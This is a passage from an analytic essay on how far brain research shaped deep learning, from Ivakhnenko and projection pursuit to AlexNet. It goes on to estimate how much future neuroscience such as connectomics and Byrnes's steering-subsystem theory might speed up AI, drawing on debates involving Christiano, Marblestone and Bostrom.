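output = a + bx + cy + dxy + ex² + fy²

Regression, a standard way to fit equations, finds the six coefficients that best predict the right answer. The program keeps the units that do best on separate data and uses their outputs as inputs to the next layer. A single unit can compute exclusive or, since x + y − 2xy equals 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 when both or neither are. Schmidhuber therefore argues that Ivakhnenko and Lapa had solved Minsky and Papert's problem four years before *Perceptrons* came out. The highest power can double with each layer, so the eight-layer network Ivakhnenko described in 1971 could in principle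 represent polynomials of degree 256.

Ivakhnenko's method was deep learning in the sense that several layers learned useful intermediate quantities. But the program fixed each layer before it built the next, so later layers could not correct earlier ones. The search over pairs also required a lot of computation, since an image of 28 × 28 pixels has 306,936 pairs of inputs for the first layer alone. The method was not wholly independent of brain research either, because Ivakhnenko's 1971 paper describes the structure as "perceptronlike".

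Projection pursuit regression has a cleaner origin. Jerome Friedman and Werner Stuetzle published it in 1981, and it grew out of a statistical technique for finding informative angles from which to view data with many dimensions. It predicts a quantity with

prediction = sum of curve(weighted sum of the inputs)

The program fits both the weights and the shape of each curve. The fitted model is a network with one hidden layer, in which every unit has its own nonlinear function. For example, two units can multiply two numbers, because xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) ÷ 4. With inputs of 3 and 2, that gives (25 − 1) ÷ 4 = 6.

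Friedman and Stuetzle's model had no second hidden layer, and they had no efficient way to train thousands of units together. Their program added terms one at a time and stopped when another term made little difference. Statisticians of the period usually had small datasets and wanted models they could interpret, so they had little reason to build anything deeper.

Language researchers had better reasons to build large models. Claude Shannon had used statistics to predict the next letter or word of a text in the 1940s, and a group at IBM applied the approach to speech recognition from the 1970s. If "cup of" occurs 1,000 times in a collection of text and "cup of tea" 300 times, the estimated probability of "tea" after "cup of" is 0.3. Large language models also learn by predicting what comes next. In 2007 Thorsten Brants and colleagues at Google trained a counting model on up to two trillion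 words, and their translations kept improving as they added text. Language researchers therefore had the task, the data and the habit of scaling up without using the brain as a model.

Counting word sequences gave no way to generalise. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows eight trillion sequences of three words, most of which never occur, and counts alone can't show that "cocoa" is like "tea". In 1990 Scott Deerwester and colleagues, working on information retrieval, solved part of the problem. They compressed a table of words and documents so that each word became a short list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar documents. Yoshua Bengio's group trained such lists inside a neural network that predicted the next word, and published a full account in 2003. A statistician could have taken that step by using gradient descent to learn the lists. This is probably the most plausible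 route to modern AI without the brain as a model, since speech recognition, translation and web search gave companies strong incentives to predict words better.

### Persistence when networks performed poorly

The best argument for the brain's importance is that its example encouraged people to keep working on neural networks. In the early 2000s most machine learning researchers preferred other methods, including support vector machines, which separate categories with a boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. These performed well, and their training procedure was guaranteed to find the best solution to the mathematical problem it was designed to solve. Neural networks had no such guarantee, so a researcher judging only by the published results might reasonably have given them up.

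Hinton (2006) called support vector machines the "current version of denial" because they use a single layer of features that does not adapt. In O'Reilly's *Adapting ideas from neuroscience for AI*, he said he studied the brain because "it's the thing that works". According to Scientific American's *As Machines Get Smarter, Evidence Grows that They Learn Like Us*, he planned to build simple models of the brain with a variety of learning algorithms and see which worked. Someone with that plan would treat a failed algorithm as a reason to try another. Hinton (2005) admitted that his attempts had failed as theories of how the brain learns, but said they had produced "two neat tricks" for training models.

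The same belief persuaded the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, which in 2004 started a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. Hinton had proposed it with Bengio, David Fleet and others, and he led it for ten years. The proposal, quoted in CIFAR (2024), aimed to discover how the brain learns and interprets visual information, and to use those insights to build computers that learn in similar ways. The members included LeCun as well as neuroscientists, physicists and psychologists, according to CIFAR's *Our story*. Brain Canada's *Creating computers that work like the human brain* says that CIFAR "took a risk" on researchers who wanted to revive interest in neural networks. The proposal is good evidence that the brain was part of the case for funding, because it was written before there was a success to take credit for.

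Bengio and LeCun had less purely biological motives. Bengio has said he was drawn to the field by the hope that a few simple principles could explain human intelligence and help people build intelligent machines. LeCun became interested as a student when he read Seymour Papert's description of the perceptron in a book about language and learning. He also had a practical reason to persist, because his networks were already reading cheques. In a 2015 interview with IEEE Spectrum, he said he disliked hearing that deep learning works just like the brain.

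Hinton's interest in the brain kept him working on neural networks for decades, but it also made him slower to adopt backpropagation, their most important algorithm. When Rumelhart told him about it in 1982, Hinton gave several reasons why it would fail. He then spent more than a year on the Boltzmann machine, which he thought must be how the brain learns.

### Cheap processors and large datasets

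Sales of video games paid for the development of graphics processors, and the web supplied photographs and text for training. Neither depended on a theory of the brain. In Wenz's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains*, the MIT computer scientist Patrick Winston says that neural networks had "no impressive results until computers grew up". Nils Nilsson, another computer scientist, credits advances in computing power and large databases with making deep learning possible.

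Work in Switzerland suggests that without the CIFAR programme, the breakthrough in vision would probably have come at most one to three years later. In 2010 Dan Cireşan and others in Schmidhuber's group used graphics processors to train deep networks by ordinary backpropagation, without pretraining, and set a record on a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their convolutional network then won four image contests in a row between May 2011 and September 2012, the last shortly before AlexNet's victory. Schmidhuber has an interest in this history, which he acknowledges, but the contest dates don't depend on his judgement.

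That doesn't rule out the brain's influence, because Cireşan's network also descended from Fukushima's. But if nobody had ever built an artificial neuron, programmers by 2010 would still have had efficient ways to compute gradients, projection pursuit, numerical descriptions of words, fast processors and employers who profited from better predictions. Large datasets would also have made some rival methods harder to use. The usual nonlinear support vector machine compares training examples in pairs, and ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs form about 720 billion pairs. Gradient descent can process the photographs in small groups.

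Vision programs of the time already processed images in several stages, most of them designed by hand, so somebody might have tried to train all the stages together. They would then have had to discover how to share weights, choose starting values and keep gradients from fading. Neural network researchers took more than 20 years to solve these problems, but mostly with slow computers and few people. With fast computers and commercial funding, 5 to 15 years seems a reasonable guess, though there is no comparable case to base an estimate on.

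### Necessary, helpful or irrelevant

The view that deep learning needed the brain as a model fits best with Hassabis and colleagues' argument that workable designs are rare. One fact in its favour is that nearly everyone who trained layered networks before 1990 started from neurons or the mind, and even Ivakhnenko compared his method to a perceptron. But this may only reflect who was interested in such networks when they had little practical use. People with other aims were approaching the same methods through statistical models of language.

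Schmidhuber's mathematical history offers the most support for the view that the brain made no difference, though he says that it inspired some of the research. He starts with the chain rule in 1676 and linear regression around 1800, which he calls the first neural network because it has the same equation as a network with one layer of weights. His chronology is good evidence that the mathematics was available, but weaker evidence that people would have used it, since Linnainmaa's method attracted little notice for more than 15 years and Ho rejected an extension of ideas from his own field.

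The evidence best supports the third answer, that deep learning would have arisen without the brain as a model, but some years later. Hinton's comparison of restricted Boltzmann machines with enzymes suggests the same about one part of the history. Rumelhart similarly accepted that there had been several earlier discoveries of backpropagation, but said that "no one had really done anything with them". He and his colleagues had a use for the method because they wanted to explain how people learn.

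Having the brain as a model probably brought deep learning forward by closer to a decade than to the 67 years between McCulloch and Pitts's paper and the first record-breaking networks on graphics processors. For most of that time computers were too slow and datasets too small for deep learning to do much, so a later start would have delayed progress less than it seems.

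## What the record implies for the effect of further brain research on AI

The brain probably brought deep learning forward by several years, mostly through a few general ideas that engineers now have. How much time new research would save depends on four things: how many usable findings it produces, how likely engineers are to adopt each one, how long adoption takes, and how much each finding adds to what more computing power would have achieved anyway. A rough estimate of the spillover is

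time saved = usable findings × chance of adoption within the period × time saved by each

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten years of research produce four usable findings, that engineers eventually adopt a quarter of them, and that each adopted finding saves six months. The eventual saving is 4 × 0.25 × 6 = 6 months. If only a tenth of the adoptions happen within ten years, the saving in that time is about 18 days. The estimate assumes that the findings solve different problems, since two solutions to one problem don't save twice as much time.

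### Fifty years from the cat's cortex to AlexNet

The best-documented case took half a century.

| Step | Years | What engineers lacked at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Hubel and Wiesel's 1962 paper to the neocognitron, 1980 | 18 | A layered design that recognised a shape in any position |
| Neocognitron to LeCun's trained network, 1989 | 9 | A practical way to train all the layers together |
| LeCun's network to AlexNet, 2012 | 23 | Large image collections and fast processors |

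*Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* suggests that poor contact between the two fields might explain this gap. That could account for at most the first 18 years, or 36% of it, and even that is generous, because Fukushima had built a network of line detectors by 1969. For the last 23 years, engineers already had the idea and were waiting for better computers and more data.

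A useful finding might therefore spread faster today. Elastic weight consolidation appeared in 2017, eight years after the first of the imaging studies that inspired it, though it never became a standard part of large models. Sparse coding took 25 years to get from research on the visual cortex to the study of transformers. These delays cover only findings that were eventually used, and including any that are still unused would make the average delay longer.

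With a delay of eight years, a discovery made in 2027 would reach working systems in 2035. Adam Marblestone, who wants far more brain mapping, accepted on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the mapping would matter little for AI if AI transforms the world within a few years. He guessed that such a transformation was more like ten years away, but said he had no strong argument that language models couldn't bring it about sooner.

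### The declining value of old insights

In 2022 Cameron Berg, a recent cognitive science graduate, discussed the paper by Zador and colleagues in *AI researchers announce NeuroAI agenda*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He argued that people who work on AI safety should take a brain-based route to general AI more seriously because 27 prominent researchers had endorsed it. His main critic, whom another participant calls only "Paul", was almost certainly Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI.

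Christiano replied that the relative importance of existing insights from neuroscience had been "consistently decaying over time", while scaling up simple systems had worked much better than almost all sceptics expected. He added that DeepMind used to emphasise its inspiration from the brain but had gradually stopped, in his view because the brain hadn't contributed to its major results.

Berg objected that several of the 27, including LeCun and Bengio, were credible judges of where AI was heading and seemed to disagree with Christiano. Christiano answered that a view can have 27 distinguished supporters and still be losing support overall. He cited a survey in which about 17% of language-processing researchers thought scaling would solve practically any problem in their field, and guessed that the share was below 5% before 2018. Berg replied that some of the 27 held senior posts at leading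 laboratories and could steer research towards the brain. He added that a straight line through Christiano's two figures would reach 56% in 2035, but doubted that the trend would hold. The survey doesn't settle the matter, because the earlier figure is a guess.

A third participant blamed poor instruments for the decline and suggested that, with enough funding, functional MRI, which maps brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, might become 100 times sharper within ten years. Christiano conceded that better measurements could produce a different, more directly useful kind of insight, though he didn't expect it to come from MRI. He was probably right about MRI, because blood oxygen changes over seconds while nerve cells fire in milliseconds, so even a very sharp image would miss most of what individual cells do. Christiano still thought the trend was important evidence, especially against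 a paper that appealed to neuroscience's past influence.

Events since 2022 have mostly supported Christiano's view. Language models have become much better at mathematics and programming, while their components have moved further from biology. Zador himself, in Middlebrooks's *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI* (2024), called transformers "almost a counter-example to the successes of NeuroAI". He hasn't given up on NeuroAI, but its past successes are now a weaker argument for it.

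### More data and harder tasks

If neuroscience gave AI few usable ideas in the past because it had so little data, its record may be a poor guide to what larger datasets will contribute. Hubel and Wiesel described 303 cells in 1962. The MICrONS project, which published its main results in *Nature* in 2025, recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in one mouse and mapped roughly 500 million synapses in the same piece of brain. However, MICrONS hasn't yet given AI developers a widely used algorithm.

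Dwarkesh Patel raised a harder objection with Marblestone. Researchers can read every weight in a language model and still can't explain why it is intelligent, so he asked why a connectome, a complete map of a brain's connections, would be any better. Marblestone replied that he wants to describe brains the way engineers describe networks, by their architecture, learning rule, starting state and training signals, rather than find out how a brain represents the Golden Gate Bridge. A connectome doesn't reveal a learning rule directly, but it can eliminate some candidates. Nobody knows, for instance, whether the prefrontal cortex connects to the areas for hearing in the same way as to the areas for vision, and answering such questions one experiment at a time is very slow.

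Marblestone would start with theories from AI, so his reply deals with Gershman's point that nobody can see a computational principle just by looking at neural data. But a map used this way would mostly help researchers choose among algorithms they had already thought of. Such validation would probably save engineers less time than a new mechanism would.

Zador and colleagues expect the largest gains in physical skills. They propose an "embodied Turing test", which an artificial animal passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from the real animal's. An artificial beaver would have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel would have to jump through trees. Researchers would start with simple animals such as worms and work up to primates. They might find useful designs in brains, such as lower levels of control that act partly on their own, or slow planning that turns into a fast reflex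 with practice.

They argue that evolution spent hundreds of millions of years on perception and movement and very little time on abstract thought, so building a machine with an animal's skills would be most of the work of reaching human-level intelligence. But models now write complex programs and solve hard mathematical problems, while no robot has a squirrel's agility. This weakens the claim that animal skills have to come first, though engineers still have a lot to learn in robotics. One participant in the LessWrong discussion, who had a background in brain-like hardware, similarly expected ordinary deep learning to reach general AI first and thought that brain-derived methods would be most useful for sensing and movement on low-power machines.

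### Marblestone and Byrnes on training signals

Marblestone proposes, more specifically, studying the brain's training signals. In his Asterisk essay he divides AI research into architectures, learning rules and training signals, and argues that AI has "substantially mastered" the first two. Language models learn mainly from a simple signal, how accurately they predict the next piece of text. Marblestone suspects that evolution built many complicated signals, which train different parts of the brain at different stages of life.

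He builds on the work of Steve Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and hippocampus, and a steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The learning subsystem starts with very little knowledge and builds a model of the world. The steering subsystem is mostly fixed at birth and supplies the rewards and reflexes that shape what the learning subsystem learns.

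The difficulty is that people feel shame in front of a respected colleague, although evolution couldn't have wired in the concept of a colleague. Byrnes's solution is a set of circuits he calls Thought Assessors. Marblestone explains them with a spider:

1. The steering subsystem has its own crude vision, and it makes a person flinch when something small and dark moves quickly towards them.
2. A Thought Assessor learns to predict the flinch from whatever was active in the learning subsystem just before it.
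3. The cells that represent spiders turn out to be good predictors, so their connections to the Thought Assessor survive while others weaken.
4. The words "there's a spider on your back" activate the same cells, so the person reacts without seeing anything.

An instinct can become attached to an abstract idea in this way, even though the circuits behind the instinct never represent the idea. Byrnes thinks the brain may have hundreds or thousands of such predictors, for reactions as different as goosebumps and laughter.

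Some evidence fits the theory. A 2023 study of the mouse brain found a disproportionate share of cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if most of evolution's detailed instructions were there. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre. In young songbirds, dopamine cells respond to how closely a note matches the song the bird is trying to copy, and these error signals are suppressed when the bird sings to a mate. But the hypothalamus also controls hunger, temperature and hormones, so it might need many cell types even if it played no part in training the cortex. Marblestone admits that Byrnes hasn't worked out the details, and that testing them would probably take large mapping projects and more than a few years.

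It's also debatable whether AI researchers have neglected training signals. Developers already train language models on human preferences, on the results of running code and on scores from other models. Brain research might add a way to tie a few fixed goals to concepts that the machine learns later. But Marblestone concedes that Byrnes's model may have little relevance to AI safety if large language models are enough for general intelligence, because they don't learn the way Byrnes describes.

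### What developers and funders are doing

Prominent developers still talk about the brain, but usually to point out what machines can't do. Ilya Sutskever, who co-designed AlexNet and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that current models generalise far worse than people. He said that thinking about the brain guides his research, as long as one picks out what is fundamental. For example, he considers the artificial neuron a great idea but doubts that the folds of the cortex matter. He also said he knew of no good theory of how evolution encodes high-level desires. Marblestone offers Byrnes's theory as an answer.

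A month later Hassabis said on DeepMind's podcast that the company divides its effort about equally between scaling and innovation. He often names continual learning as an ability current systems lack. Sutskever and Hassabis both treat human abilities as targets, so neuroscience would contribute only if it showed how the brain produces them.

E11 Bio, one of the smaller organisations trying to find out, aims to make connectomes much cheaper. Marblestone cites a Wellcome Trust report that put the first complete map of a mouse brain at several billion dollars, and E11 hopes new methods will cut this to the low tens of millions. A human brain is about 1,000 times larger, so mapping one would still cost $10–30 billion at a rate of $10–30 million per mouse brain. Marblestone would settle for maps of a mouse brain, the steering subsystem of a human brain and the whole brains of several mammals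 with different social instincts, which he thinks would cost between hundreds of millions and a few billion dollars. He has an interest in this work because he runs Convergent Research, which backs E11.

The Astera Institute, which employs Byrnes, has started a project based on the ideas of the neuroscientist Doris Tsao. She wants vision systems to have built-in knowledge that objects have surfaces and can hide one another, so that they need less training. Sutton warned against building in such knowledge in "The Bitter Lesson", but doing so may still help where data is scarce. The start-up Flapping Airplanes raised $180 million in January 2026 to build models that learn from much less data. Its founders cite the brain as proof that this is possible but don't plan to copy it closely, so their success would be little evidence about the value of new neuroscience.

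The *NIH BRAIN NeuroAI Workshop 2024 Final Program Book* (2024) describes a meeting on how the NIH BRAIN Initiative's data and tools could speed up work that combines neuroscience and AI. But the initiative's budget fell from $680 million in 2023 to $402 million in 2024 and $321 million in 2025. If brain research does speed up AI, American public funding has been doing less to support it.

### Why supporters of brain emulation care

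Whole brain emulation would mean scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working copy of it on a computer. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered whether this would be a safer route to machine intelligence than ordinary AI. An emulation might keep the motives of the person it copied, and people would have a better idea of what it could do. But the necessary research would reveal how parts of the brain work, probably before anyone could copy a whole one. Engineers could use that knowledge to build what Bostrom called neuromorphic AI, which might have much of the brain's ability without human motives.

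Supporters of emulation therefore face a problem whether the spillover is large or small. If it's large, their research may speed up the kind of AI they hope to avoid, while a small spillover makes the research less dangerous but means ordinary AI will probably arrive first anyway. Bostrom added that emulations might later build AI themselves, so the world would have to survive two risky transitions. He thought that developing emulation first should appeal only to people who are quite pessimistic about humanity's ability to manage AI without it.

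If Byrnes's theory is right, the effect also depends on which part of the brain researchers study. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Marblestone explained Byrnes's worry that a machine needs far fewer innate drives to be intelligent than to have human-like social instincts. Research on the learning subsystem would then mainly make AI more capable, while research on the steering subsystem might help make it safe. That is a reason to map the hypothalamus before the cortex, though a whole-brain map covers both. In Asterisk, Marblestone also warns that people could understand perfectly how the human brain is steered and still not know how to steer a superintelligence.

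### Observations that would change the estimate

The strongest evidence for a larger spillover would be a method that engineers took from a recent finding about the brain and that large AI companies adopted because it worked. An ablation would have to show that the borrowed part caused the improvement, a test the Hierarchical Reasoning Model failed. The method should also be new to engineers. Two or three such cases within ten years of the original findings would suggest a higher yield and a shorter delay than in the past.

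The first complete mouse connectome will be a useful test, particularly if researchers say beforehand which learning rules it could rule out. If they study it for several years and find only matches to known algorithms, Christiano's view will look more plausible. The most informative comparison for Byrnes's theory would be between related species with different social instincts. He would expect differences in their steering circuits to predict what each species finds rewarding and learns most easily.

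Progress in AI itself matters just as much. Brain research will have fewer problems left to solve if developers achieve continual learning and human-like data efficiency by engineering alone, but the brain's solutions will become more valuable if developers still can't achieve those abilities with much more computing power. AI systems that can run their own experiments could raise or lower the estimate, since they would make it easier both to test ideas from neuroscience and to find good methods without them.
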